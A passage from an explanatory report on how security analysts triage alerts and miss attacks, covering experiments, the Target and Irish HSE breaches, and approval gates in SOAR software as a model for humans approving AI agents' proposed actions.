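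Scoring the explanations also involved some judgment. Three researchers rated them and initially agreed on 82% of the ratings. One researcher would have rejected "developer test," the only answer to the developer case that the team accepted. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it poorly, and most analysts said they needed more time. Still, many of the failures are hard to blame on wording. Some analysts gave the name of the alert as the explanation, or said that the security software had recognized a file as malicious, which would be true of any alert from that software.

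Neither confidence nor experience guaranteed a good explanation. A participant with more than ten years in IT gave one of the weakest sets of answers. The three best performers compared several fields in the logs and checked them against the center's database of devices. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or that database.

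A correct answer without a reason may be enough to close a harmless alert, but it is a poor basis for approving an action. Suppose software proposes disabling the account of the Leeds employee who seemed to sign in from Singapore, and an operator agrees. Her manager asks why she is locked out. If the operator can only reply that the software flagged the account, the manager cannot tell whether the operator checked anything. The manager could verify or dispute a more specific answer, such as that the employee had no VPN connection and that the Singapore session began forwarding her email to an outside address.

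The reason also matters before anybody complains, because an analyst taking over the case needs it to decide whether to restore the account. An operator who tries to explain a proposed action might also notice that the evidence does not support it. Experienced people can sometimes recognize a problem correctly before they can put it into words, and a center should not ignore them. But this depends on having seen similar cases, and an AI agent may propose an action that the operator has never seen before. A fluent explanation can also be wrong, so somebody else still needs to check operators' written reasons from time to time.

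### Shortcuts taken by the organization

Analysts see only the alerts that their center has chosen to receive. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), a study from Delft University of Technology, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people from nine organizations who write or change detection rules. Seven worked for the same organization, and most of the others held senior positions.

The interviewees mostly judged rules after putting them into use, by how many alerts and false positives they produced. The researchers conclude that these criteria limit the analysts' workload but do little to improve detection. Many centers also buy rule sets, often containing tens of thousands of rules, designed to cover as many threats as possible. The centers then have to switch off the noisy rules, adjust them or put up with the noise.

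These choices can be reasonable, since a rule that fires constantly takes attention away from the others, and a center gains nothing from a rule that detects attacks on software its network does not have. But a noisy rule causes complaints the day it goes live, while there is no record of the attacks a switched-off rule would have caught. Vermeer and colleagues found almost no process for learning from missed attacks. Some centers tried to compensate by watching for new threats elsewhere, but that does not reveal what they missed on their own networks.

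The center may not lose much by switching off any one rule, but the decision affects every later alert from that rule, whereas an analyst who closes one alert too quickly misses at most one attack. The risk seems real, since some incidents in the Eindhoven study had triggered only old rules.

### Which shortcuts are skill and which are error

The five studies describe at least nine shortcuts. The researchers did not classify them as good or bad, and most could be either, depending on the case.

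| Shortcut | Skilled economy or error? |
|---|---|
| Closing an alert as soon as one fact shows that the attack failed | Economy, if the fact comes from the right log and rules out the whole attack |
| Using knowledge of the customer's business to explain odd activity | Economy, as long as the knowledge is up to date |
| Closing a familiar kind of alert from memory | Economy if the analyst confirms the usual cause; error if the name of the alert decides the matter |
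| Skipping related alerts | Economy if the attack clearly failed; otherwise an error, because one alert may be part of a larger attack |
| Ignoring alerts from a tool that does not explain them | Error, because a poor explanation does not make the activity harmless |
| Giving the tool's own label as the reason for a verdict | Error, because the analyst has not checked the tool |
| Passing every doubtful alert to the customer | Error for the system as a whole, though it protects the analyst |
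| Narrowing a noisy rule | Economy, if somebody tests what the new version misses |
| Switching off a noisy rule | Economy if the rule has no use on that network; otherwise an error that is very hard to detect |

Analysts have trouble learning on the job which alerts they can safely dismiss. Most alerts are harmless, so even a careless dismissal is usually correct, and a dismissal that lets an attack through may not be discovered for months, if ever. Practice could make analysts faster without making them better at spotting real attacks.

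None of the five studies measures how many attacks these shortcuts let through. In two, researchers asked analysts and managers about their work, and the Delft researchers asked people who manage rules. Moosmann and colleagues had only two clearly real cases. Kersten and colleagues could have counted the misses in their 2025 experiments, which used staged attacks, but they reported what the analysts looked at, not whether the analysts' verdicts were right.

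## Experiments that measured how many attacks reviewers miss

To count the attacks that reviewers miss, researchers need to know beforehand which items are attacks, and a working center's records don't contain that information. A few researchers have instead made up their own alerts or emails, or planted attacks in a center's traffic, and then checked what people caught. Their results conflict on whether people miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rarer.

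### Judging impossible travel

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reports a study of 52 people, mostly students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, recruited in fall 2019. Each participant played a junior security analyst who had to pass each alert to a senior colleague or dismiss it. The alerts were for "impossible travel," when an employee signs in from two places, such as Leeds and then Singapore, too quickly to have travelled between them.

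Every alert listed two cities, the number of successful and failed sign-ins from each, the kind of internet provider, the shortest time between the sign-ins and the likelihood that the user had a VPN. Participants could consult a guide with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. In one attack case, the sign-ins came from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers, with no sign of a VPN. In a harmless case from the *Cry Wolf* dataset, they came from Miami and London 0.9 hours apart. The Miami sign-in was through a mobile network, and a traveler's phone may connect through its home country first.

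After five practice alerts, each participant judged 50 more, along with two dummy alerts with instructions on which answer to choose. The researchers discarded the answers of one participant who failed this check. For 25 of the remaining participants, half of the 50 alerts were false alarms. For the other 26, 43 were false alarms (86%). Participants did not know the share of false alarms, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right.

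| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated (sensitivity), mean | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Real alerts escalated, median | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Real alerts escalated, lowest and highest | 0.31 and 1.00 | 0.29 and 1.00 |
| Precision, median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Verdicts that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alert, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

On average, participants missed 22% of real alerts in the 50% group and 31% in the 86% group. But the median miss rate was lower in the 86% group (14%, against 17% in the 50% group), and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the false alarm share, because there were only seven real alerts and a single mistake moved a participant's miss rate by 14 percentage points. Miss rates also varied far more within each group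 than between the groups. The weakest participant in each group missed about 70% of the real alerts, and the strongest missed none.

### Why precision fell

The drop in precision was large and statistically significant. At the median, one in five of the 50% group's escalations was harmless, compared with two in three of the 86% group's. The large number of false alarms seems to have made people worse at telling real alerts from harmless ones.

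The group averages suggest otherwise, since they imply that the 50% group escalated about seven of its 25 harmless alerts (28%) and the 86% group about ten of its 43 (23%). People who saw more false alarms therefore escalated more harmless alerts in total, but a slightly smaller share of them.

If the 50% group had judged the other group's alerts at its own rates, escalating 78% of the real ones and 28% of the harmless ones, it would have escalated 5.5 of the seven real alerts and 12 of the 43 harmless ones. Its precision would have been 31%, almost the same as the 86% group's 33%. The mix of alerts alone can therefore explain the drop in precision, by the same arithmetic that Axelsson applied to detectors when attacks are rare.

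Layman and Roden's participants judged about three-quarters of the alerts correctly, whether false alarms made up 50% of the alerts or a larger share. Lowering the share to 50% would save a lot of wasted investigation, but Layman and Roden also conclude that it would make analysts significantly more accurate, which this result doesn't show.

Escalating was also the safe choice, because participants faced no penalty for it and, in the scenario, a senior analyst would take a second look. One person in the 86% group wrote that only a few alerts had clearly needed escalating, but that they had escalated many more so that no threat would go unnoticed. The group escalated about 29% of its alerts, twice the share that were real. In a working center, somebody has to investigate the extra cases, and if senior analysts complain about them, junior analysts might escalate less and miss more.

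### Little sign of fatigue

Participants with more false alarms took about 37% longer over each alert, whereas alert fatigue would have led them to dismiss alerts more quickly and carelessly. The two groups were equally confident in their verdicts, and their ratings of mental effort and frustration did not differ significantly.

The experiment was unlikely to produce fatigue. The 86% group spent an average of 19 minutes on the task, while an analyst may have closed the same kind of alert for months. Participants also had little reason to distrust the tool, since they didn't know how often it was wrong. Layman and Roden cite earlier experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the operators responded to it about that often. Participants in both groups sped up during the session, but either practice or tiredness could explain that.

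Even the difference in speed is uncertain. In his thesis on the same participants, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) admits that he accidentally put all 20 students from one information security class in the 50% group, where they were the majority. Most of the people who had volunteered outside class ended up in the 86% group. Volunteers took 23.6 minutes on average, compared with 16.7 for all participants, so the 86% group may have been slower partly because it had more volunteers. The 2023 paper describes the assignment as random and does not mention the mistake.

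### A change to the answer key

The thesis also reaches the opposite conclusion about misses from the same answers. There, Roden counted only two of the high group's 50 alerts as real, a false alarm share of 96%. That group caught 98% of its real alerts on average, compared with 84% for the 50% group. Roden concluded that people who see mostly harmless activity become very good at noticing anything unusual, and said this matched his own experience as an analyst.

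Five alerts seem to account for the reversal. The thesis describes a pool of 25 real and 48 harmless alerts, while the *Cry Wolf* dataset has 30 real and 43 harmless. The project's data page, *Cry Wolf simulated events*, offers two versions that differ in the time between sign-ins for five alerts. The researchers probably noticed that the times they had given these alerts made the travel impossible after all, although they do not explain the change.

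If the two original real alerts stayed on the list, the 86% group must have escalated about 57% of the five new ones to reach its average of 0.69. That group would then have missed 2% of the original real alerts, one of which Roden had designed to be obvious, and 43% of the new ones. That gap is several times larger than any difference between the two groups. A miss rate therefore depends heavily on how well the test's designer hides the attacks.

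### When only one email in a hundred is an attack

Attacks were far from rare in either of Layman and Roden's groups. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested much lower rates in *Hacking The Human*. They asked 30 people to pick out the attacks among 300 emails each. The attacks were phishing attempts or messages with malicious attachments, and they made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails, depending on the group. Before starting, everyone had to identify at least 80% of the attacks in a set of 20 practice emails.

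Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. According to Roden's summary, people in the 1% group also took the longest to respond, so rushing did not cause their misses. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox" because a filter that removes most attacks makes the person behind it more likely to miss the rest.

They also found that accuracy declined logarithmically as attacks became rarer, meaning that each tenfold drop in frequency lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points. About 0.01% of alerts at NCSA came from true attacks, a hundredth of the rate in the 1% group, so the same curve would put accuracy there two more drops lower. This extrapolation is unreliable, because three frequencies are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and a logarithmic curve eventually predicts an accuracy below zero. The result at 1% is also uncertain, because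 each person in that group saw only three attacks.

The two experiments may not conflict. Layman and Roden suggest that people miss a larger share of attacks only when attacks are truly rare, and attacks made up at least 14% of the alerts in their experiment. This seems the most likely explanation, but the tasks also differ. Roden points out that most people know email and its risks much better than they know intrusion alerts. His participants might have struggled with some alerts however common attacks were.

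### Practice, pace and time on watch

If rarity does cause misses, it could do so in two ways. People might demand more evidence before calling something an attack, and so miss more attacks but raise fewer false alarms. Or they might become worse at telling attacks from harmless activity, and make more mistakes of both kinds.

An experiment by Varun Dutt and colleagues (2012), which Layman and Roden summarize, points to the second. Some participants trained on a set of alerts in which 52% were real threats, and others on a set in which 12% were. Everyone then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained on the 52% set caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. Since everyone's final test had the same share of threats, the difference must have come from the training.

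A likely reason is that the people who trained with rare threats had seen too few examples to recognize one. Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2012), in *Cyber Situation Awareness*, used instance-based learning theory to model how defenders detect attacks. The theory holds that a person judges a new case by recalling similar ones, which would leave an analyst at NCSA with very little to recall. Training on many real examples might make up for some of that, but it is harder to say how long the benefit would last once the analyst returned to a queue of harmless alerts.

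Layman and Roden's averages fit the other pattern, if they fit any. The 86% group escalated a smaller share of both real and harmless alerts, as people do when they demand more evidence. But the differences are small and depend on the revised answer key.

How fast events arrive matters, as well as how rare attacks are. Research on vigilance began with radar operators in the Second World War, who became much less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch. *The Watching*, MITRE's review of this research, reports that the decline was steepest when signals were brief. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2014) studied signal probability and event rate in network defense. Sawyer's *Cyber Vigilance: The Human Factor*, an article linked to US Air Force research, reports that performance improved when a larger share of events were signals and worsened when events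 came faster. The poor performance came with a high mental workload.

These effects compound each other in a real center, because adding a noisy rule both lowers the share of alerts that are real and leaves less time for each one. Layman and Roden's participants, who had no deadline, chose to spend 15 to 21 seconds on alerts that already contained all the evidence. The team at NCSA had at most about that long for each alert, and its alerts were far less complete. An attacker could also slow the defenders down on purpose. Sawyer warns of tactics that would "hack the human rather than the machine," as some of the intruders at NCSA had tried to do.

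### Planting attacks in a center's traffic

In all of these experiments, participants saw prepared items and gave a verdict on each. Analysts usually have to find the important alerts first. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, developed a way to test this at Eindhoven University of Technology. They took the idea from LIGO, an observatory that detects ripples in spacetime. Its physicists also look for rare events of unknown size, and they inject artificial signals to check that they would notice a real one. The method has four steps:

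1. Build a library of network traffic recorded during individual stages of an attack, such as scanning for targets, breaking in or downloading malware.
2. Combine several stages into a complete attack and change the addresses so that it appears to target machines on the center's own network.
3. Play the attack into the center's sensors at a time that the analysts don't know, either on the live network or mixed with ordinary traffic recorded earlier.
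4. Compare the analysts' reports with the attack, whose details the testers know.

When testers run the attacks themselves, they know which ones analysts should catch, and the analysts can keep using their normal tools. A center can also run the same attacks before and after a change, such as a new set of rules, to see whether its analysts catch more.

Rosso and colleagues tried the method on 124 master's students, who worked in 63 small groups with the software of a real SOC at the university. About half of the groups used the detection software's 19,731 default rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules about activity that was not a concern at an open university, such as the use of chat programs and Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Neither of the planted attacks triggered any of the disabled rules, so all groups received the same alerts about the attacks and differed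 only in how many other alerts they saw.

In one attack, modeled on the Mirai botnet, an intruder guessed a password and the infected machine then contacted known botnet addresses, which set off several high-priority alerts. In the other, the intruder exploited a flaw in Exim, a mail server program, and set off only one. The students had 50 minutes and knew there would be at least one attack.

| | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer rules (31 groups) |
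|---|---|---|
| Reported the Mirai attack | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
| Reported the Exim attack | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| Reported at least one attack | 57% | 71% |
| Reports about anything else | 54 | 60 |

Across both attacks, the groups with the default rules missed 70% and the others missed 53%. The difference was statistically significant for the Exim attack (p = 0.03) but not for Mirai (p = 0.36). This is better evidence that clutter hides attacks than Layman and Roden's experiment, because both sets of groups received identical alerts about the attacks. It also suggests that a single important alert is easier to miss in the clutter than a group of them. However, it does not show that the students were tired or had stopped trusting the system. Rosso and colleagues think that the groups with more alerts were either overwhelmed or ran out of time.

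The miss rates are probably too high. A report counted only if it gave the exact addresses of the attacker and the victim, and the researchers found several that almost certainly contained typing errors. The students also had only half an hour of instruction and practice.

The groups with fewer rules filed more reports about things other than the planted attacks, so cutting rules did not make the students more selective. The researchers had found no sign of real attacks in the recorded traffic, so most of these reports were probably false alarms. But students could file up to five reports without penalty and earned a bonus for identifying an attacker, so they had an incentive to report anything suspicious.

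Some groups found an attack without understanding how it worked. Only 10 of the 22 groups that reported the Mirai attack knew that the intruder had got in through a weak password. For the Exim attack, 22 of 26 groups correctly identified the method. The number of rules did not significantly affect these answers. The analysts in Moosmann's study had a similar problem, often reaching the right verdict without a valid reason.

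### How the test conditions affect the miss rates

In Roden's experiment, most participants knew little about security. Only 10 of the 52 answered at least five of seven basic questions about computer networks correctly, and just two had worked in cybersecurity. Those two provide almost no evidence that experience helps, although Roden thought they showed its value. They had by far the highest precision (0.77), but both were in the 50% group, where precision averaged 0.75 anyway.

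Experience probably helps. Roden describes a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which general expertise improved detection, and knowledge of the particular network was especially useful. Students judging invented alerts lack knowledge of the network. But Layman and Roden point out that many centers assign triage to novices, so their participants may have been similar to real front-line staff.

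Many participants were there for course credit, and Roden suspected that several had rushed. When he removed the fastest quarter of participants, the high group's sensitivity rose to 100% under his original answer key. The misses might reflect students' boredom more than how analysts perform, although analysts can also get bored.

The short sessions probably make reviewers seem to miss fewer attacks than they would at work. An hour is long enough for vigilance to decline, but too short to show how months of false alarms wear down an analyst's patience. Using only one type of alert probably also makes the results look better, because participants can get used to it quickly, while a real queue contains alerts from hundreds of rules that require different knowledge.

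The lack of consequences could have raised or lowered the students' miss rates. The students could escalate freely without wasting anybody's time, which should reduce misses, but they also had nothing to lose by missing an attack and may have paid less attention. Because these distortions do not all bias the results in the same direction, no simple correction would turn their miss rates into a figure for working analysts, let alone for people who approve AI agents' cyber actions for the military.

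The recent studies of Dutch interns and full-time analysts used people closer to the job, but neither produced a usable miss rate. Planting attacks in a working center would give a more realistic figure, and Rosso and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with several analysts and a range of attacks. But a center can't measure its miss rate precisely if planted attacks are as rare as real ones. It needs about 100 planted attacks to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, and planting that many at the rate attacks succeeded at NCSA, three in 19 months, would take more than 50 years.

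A center could plant two recorded attacks a week and finish the test within a year. But attacks would then be far more common than usual, and analysts who knew about the test might watch more carefully, so the measured miss rate would probably be lower than the rate for real attacks. It would also cover only the kinds of attack that somebody had thought to record, and quiet misuse of a stolen account may leave hardly any traffic to replay.

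## Alarms raised and not acted on at Target in 2013 and the Irish health service in 2021

After a serious breach, investigators can identify which alerts came from the attack and check what people did with them, which a working center normally cannot do. Two well-documented cases are the theft of card data from Target, a US retail chain, in 2013 and the ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service in 2021. In both, security tools detected the intruders' software days before the worst damage. The tools could delete or block such software automatically, but their settings prevented this.

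### Target, November and December 2013

The main official account is the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Many of its findings are tentative because the committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its forensic examination.

The intruders reportedly got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They put malware on the checkout terminals to copy card details from memory. They then installed a second kind of malware on a server inside the network to send the details out, and Target's tools detected this second kind.

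| Date | What the intruders did | What Target's tools and staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 12 | Entered the network | |
| Nov. 15–28 | Tried the card-stealing malware on a few terminals | Symantec's antivirus software detected malicious behavior involving the server around Nov. 28 |
| Nov. 30 | Had infected most terminals; installed three versions of the data-sending malware | FireEye's detection system raised urgent alerts |
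| Dec. 2–3 | Updated the malware twice and began sending data out | FireEye raised more alerts |
| Dec. 12 | | The US Justice Department told Target about the breach |
| Dec. 15 | Lost their access | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware |

Target's security staff received the FireEye alerts but did not react, and they had not allowed the system to delete the malware automatically. The staff report does not identify who read the alerts or record whether anyone judged them harmless. It suggests that staff may have taken them for false positives if the system raised alarms often, but it gives no count of other alarms. One alert had the generic name "malware.binary," from which an analyst would have learned little. But FireEye had also reportedly identified the addresses of the outside servers that were to receive the data, which would have made the alerts much harder to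 dismiss.

The first FireEye alerts came two days before any data left the network and 12 days before the Justice Department's call. Over about two weeks, the intruders sent out 11 gigabytes, mostly card data from some 40 million accounts. They also took names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers, though public reports do not explain how the intruders reached those records.

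Acting on the first alerts might have prevented most of the card theft. Automatically deleting the data-sending malware might not have been enough by itself, because the intruders would still have been inside the network, with other malware collecting card details on the terminals. They installed five versions of the data-sending malware in four days, so they would probably have tried again. But each deletion would have delayed them and given Target's staff another chance to notice.

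### The Irish health service, March to May 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices. Its board commissioned PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which draws on interviews, internal documents and another firm's forensic investigation. The review is firmer evidence than the press reports about Target. However, the attack destroyed the central record of antivirus alerts, so the HSE could not establish which alerts had reached its central console.

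On March 18, an HSE employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On March 31, antivirus software on the employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups commonly use. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the tools but did not block them, and nobody at the HSE investigated.

The intruders did little until May 7, when they reached the HSE's servers. The antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers that day and on more over the following days, but it was in monitor mode there too. By May 12, the intruders had also broken into seven hospitals.

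The HSE did not notice the server alerts until May 12, when its outside security provider emailed the HSE's security operations team about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan. The team confirmed the same day that it had run the scans. On May 13, the provider wrote again to report unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since May 7. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers, which was unlikely to remove intruders who already controlled administrator accounts.

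A third warning came on the evening of May 12, when a hospital that PwC calls Hospital A told the HSE that the hospital's network had been compromised and that the activity seemed to come from two HSE addresses. The HSE traced the addresses to its own servers but concluded that it was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around." It did not connect the hospital's warning with the antivirus alerts.

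At about 1 a.m. on May 14, the intruders launched Conti, ransomware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. No one had stopped them in the 44 days since the first alert or the week since the first server alerts. HSE managers estimated that 80% of the IT environment was encrypted. The HSE switched off all its systems to stop the spread, and staff went back to pen and paper. At least 31 of the 54 acute hospitals canceled some services, and five radiotherapy centers stopped treatment. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, not knowing that the operation had already taken place.

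The intruders released the decryption key on May 20. PwC thinks that some data would probably have been lost without it. Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, compared with an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service, compared with an average of 70. The first comparison makes the HSE's detection look better than it was, because the HSE discovered the attack only when the ransomware locked its computers, although the antivirus software had detected the intruders' tools on day 13.

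Alert fatigue does not explain the HSE case well. The HSE had about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, two of them students. Nobody watched the antivirus alerts around the clock, and apparently nobody read the earliest ones. The people who handled the later warnings acted on the same or the next day but did not understand what the alerts meant. PwC blames a lack of expertise and the absence of a procedure for such cases. The HSE had a contract with an outside company for critical incidents but did not use it.

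### Four responses to the same intruders

The intruders also attacked organizations that responded differently, which makes the Irish case more informative than the Target one.

| Organization | Warning | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Antivirus alerts on one workstation and later on at least 16 systems | Scans, restarts and a mistaken inquiry | Ransomware ran across its network |
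| Hospital C | Antivirus alerts for Cobalt Strike on two systems | Asked its security supplier, which said the risk was low | Ransomware ran |
| Hospital A | Antivirus software detected and deleted malware on several systems | Hired incident responders, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall | No ransomware, though the intruders had opened files |
| Department of Health | Its security supplier warned of a potential attack | Called in responders, who installed software that could block attacks | Ransomware blocked on most systems |

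Automatic deletion was not enough at Hospital A, where antivirus software removed malware on May 11 but the intruders were browsing the hospital's files the next day. People had to reset the passwords and change the firewall. At the Department of Health, people decided to install the new software, which blocked the ransomware when it ran in the early hours.

Hospital C's supplier considered the risk low because it believed the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but PwC's timeline records that the software had failed to quarantine the files. The hospital did not investigate further. This resembles automation bias, except that the mistaken belief was about what the software had done, not whether its assessment was correct. Automatic containment can therefore make people more likely to miss an attack if they stop investigating once a file is reported as blocked.

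PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded as Hospital A and the Department of Health did. This seems plausible, but the HSE had a harder task because the intruders had reached its servers several days before they reached Hospital A's, and it had a much larger network to clear.

### Why the tools did not block the malware

The sources only partly support fear of disruption as an explanation for both cases, and they support it more for Target than for the HSE. The idea is that software that automatically deletes or blocks files will sometimes stop legitimate work, so an organization turns that function off and relies on its staff to act on the alerts.

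*Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on a site that tracks data breaches, relays a Bloomberg report that Target's security team had switched off automatic deletion before the attack. Bloomberg cited two people who had audited FireEye's role. The post also quotes a Reuters article in which two outside experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same because the system was known for wrongly flagging data as malware, which could halt email and web traffic. That may well have been Target's reason too, but the experts were describing customers in general, and neither the post nor the Senate staff report gives Target's own explanation.

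There is even less evidence about why the HSE's antivirus software was in monitor mode. PwC gives no reason in its timeline or technical findings. A health service has an obvious reason to worry that such software might stop a laboratory system by mistake, but PwC describes the setting alongside several signs of neglect. The software was missing from some computers and wrongly configured on some workstations, and nobody had updated its list of known threats on the first infected computer for more than a year. The setting could have been a cautious choice, a leftover from installation or an oversight.

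Whatever the reason automatic action was off, nothing happened to the malware unless a person intervened, so security depended on somebody reading the alerts promptly and understanding them. An approval gate has the same weakness if nobody answers, but it at least presents someone with a specific decision, which the alerts at Target and the HSE did not.

Monitor mode is useful as a trial. A center can record for a few weeks what the software would have blocked, check how much of it was harmless, and then switch blocking on where mistakes are rare or easy to reverse. But someone has to read the records and decide, or the software will stay in monitor mode.

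The HSE eventually had to accept far more disruption than it would have risked by isolating the first six servers on May 7. Even so, blocking may not have been the better setting all along. The HSE would have to weigh the damage from one attack against every harmless program that the software would have stopped in earlier years, and there is no record of those.

### Why breaches cannot give a miss rate

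Investigators study alarms that came before a breach, but similar alarms that people handled correctly rarely lead to a public inquiry, which limits what these cases can show.

| | Staff acted on the alarm | Staff did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Attack contained, usually without a public report | Breach, sometimes followed by an inquiry |
| Harmless activity | Wasted time or disrupted work, seldom published | Nothing happened, and nobody counted it |

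Calculating a miss rate requires counting both the correct warnings that staff acted on and the ones they didn't, but inquiries mostly cover only the second group. Suppose that 1,000 companies each receive a correct warning like Target's. If their staff act on 990 of the warnings, there are ten breaches. If they act on only 500, there are 500 breaches. Either way, every inquiry would find that somebody had ignored a correct warning, although the miss rate is 1% in the first case and 50% in the second.

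Hospital A and the Department of Health belong in the top left cell, and they are on record largely because the attack succeeded elsewhere. Two successes and two failures do not establish a miss rate of 50%. PwC looked closely at these four cases because they were connected to one disaster, not because they were typical, and it acknowledges that reviews like its own "tend to focus on what went wrong."

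The missing bottom row matters just as much for judging whether the staff were careless. Ignoring FireEye's urgent alerts would be hard to defend if Target had received only a handful that month, but if it had received thousands, most of them false, an analyst who dismissed one called "malware.binary" might have been following a rule that was nearly always right. The number of false alarms would also help to judge the decision to turn off automatic deletion, since the software might have deleted a harmless file after each one.

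*Target ignored its own warning system* reports that the hackers who attacked another retailer, Neiman Marcus, set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored because they took them for false positives. The case shows how long people can go on dismissing correct alarms. But here too the number of false alarms from the same tools is missing, so the case does not show whether staff had good reason to expect another one.

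Hindsight also makes the mistakes look worse. Investigators know which alert mattered and read it alongside the others from the same attack, while the analyst saw it among everything else that arrived that day. The HSE's failures are harder to excuse this way, because its supplier had already picked out the important alerts and emailed them to the team.

A few breaches are enough to show that a correct alarm does not guarantee a response. They can also show how a response failed, which the experiments with students mostly could not. To estimate how often responses fail, a center could have a second team investigate a random sample of the alerts its analysts had closed. This would take a great deal of work, because at NCSA 10,000 randomly chosen closed alerts would include at most about one from a true attack.

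## Approving automated containment, and a test with US Navy analysts

At Target and the HSE, the security software only raised alerts and left people to act on them. An approval gate falls between this and fully automatic action. Vendors describe in detail how these gates work, but much less research covers how people use them. The closest study is from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had US Navy analysts investigate simulated attacks with and without SOAR software.

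### How a playbook asks for approval

Splunk's *Require user input using the Prompt block* explains how to make a playbook in the company's SOAR product stop and wait for a person. For the Leeds employee whose account seemed to sign in from Singapore, the sequence might be:

1. The playbook collects evidence, such as the account's sign-in history and whether the Singapore address is on a list of known attackers.
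2. It inserts details such as the account name into a message that the playbook's author wrote in advance.
3. It sends the message to one analyst, to everyone in a role or to whoever owns the case. If it goes to a group, the first person to approve it sets the playbook running again.
4. The analyst reads the message and answers one or more questions, such as "Disable this account?"
5. The playbook disables the account if the answer is yes and follows a different branch if it is no.

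The author also sets a time limit in minutes. If the author addresses the question to whoever started the playbook, but an alert started it automatically, the approval step fails and nobody receives the question.

Splunk Lantern's *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation* recommends letting a playbook take passive steps on its own but requiring a person's approval before it goes further. The approval step can be permanent, or a center can remove it once it trusts the playbook. But a long run of approvals is weak evidence that the playbook is trustworthy, because an analyst who approved everything without reading it would produce the same record.

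The approver mainly sees what the playbook's author chose to include. An analyst who uses Splunk can open the case for more detail, but the software can also send approval requests to people who don't use it. In one example, which Splunk promotes as a way to respond faster, the software sends a network team a request, through the team's own chat or ticketing tool, to block malicious addresses found in a phishing investigation. The team answers "simple, straightforward questions" and the playbook carries out the remaining steps. The team can answer quickly but may know little about the investigation.

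A yes-or-no answer also doesn't record the approver's reasons. The analysts in Moosmann's study gave a valid explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct verdicts, and a yes-or-no prompt would not have distinguished those 22 from the other 38. Splunk lets authors add a question that the approver must answer, so a center could require a reason.

Prompts sent by email or chat also create a security risk. Splunk advises against using prompts that require no login to approve sensitive actions such as quarantining a computer, because an intruder who could read the company's email might answer the prompt.

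### Who can approve and who can refuse

Splunk's software also lets a center attach an approval gate to a piece of equipment, such as a firewall, instead of to a playbook. Splunk says actions that only read information run immediately, while actions that change something need approval if the center has named approvers for that equipment. The center decides how many approvers must agree, but a refusal from any main approver stops the action.

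If a firewall has three approvers and needs two votes, two people have to agree to block an attacker, and one can prevent the block. This makes sense where a mistaken block would do more harm than a delay, as on a server a hospital depends on, but less sense for one employee's laptop.

Approvers can also delegate their votes. In Splunk's example, an approver passes a vote to two colleagues, one of whom passes their share to two more people. All three people who end up with a share must agree before the original vote counts, and any of them can veto the action. By contrast, a center can switch on automatic self-approval, so that an action needs no second approver if whoever started it is entitled to approve it.

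Adding approvers may help less than it seems to. If two people each missed 20% of harmful actions and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 4%. But two people who read the same message are likely to make the same mistake, and each may assume the other has checked the evidence.

### When nobody answers

In Splunk, a request to a group of approvers has a deadline that depends on the case's severity. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* lists defaults of 60 minutes for high severity, 12 hours for medium and 24 hours for low. If too few of the main approvers answer in time, the request goes to a second group and the clock restarts. If that group also misses the deadline, the request goes to executives, who have the same amount of time. If they don't answer, the request expires and the action does not run.

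A high-severity request could therefore wait three hours, and a low-severity one three days. In the November 2021 break-in at NCSA, an analyst cut off the compromised server after about three and a half hours. Under Splunk's default deadlines, a high-severity request could have gone unanswered for nearly that long before its deadline passed. But centers can shorten the deadlines, and someone may answer within seconds.

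Other products handle silence differently.

| Gate | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk, question in a playbook | Usually the first person to respond | The question closes at the author's time limit |
| Splunk, approvers for a piece of equipment | A set number of approvers, any of whom can refuse | The request passes through two more groups, then expires |
| Microsoft Defender, partly automatic settings | A member of the security team | The action stays on a list and the investigation stays open |
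| LimaCharlie's tutorial | An analyst in a chat channel | The software refuses after 10 minutes |

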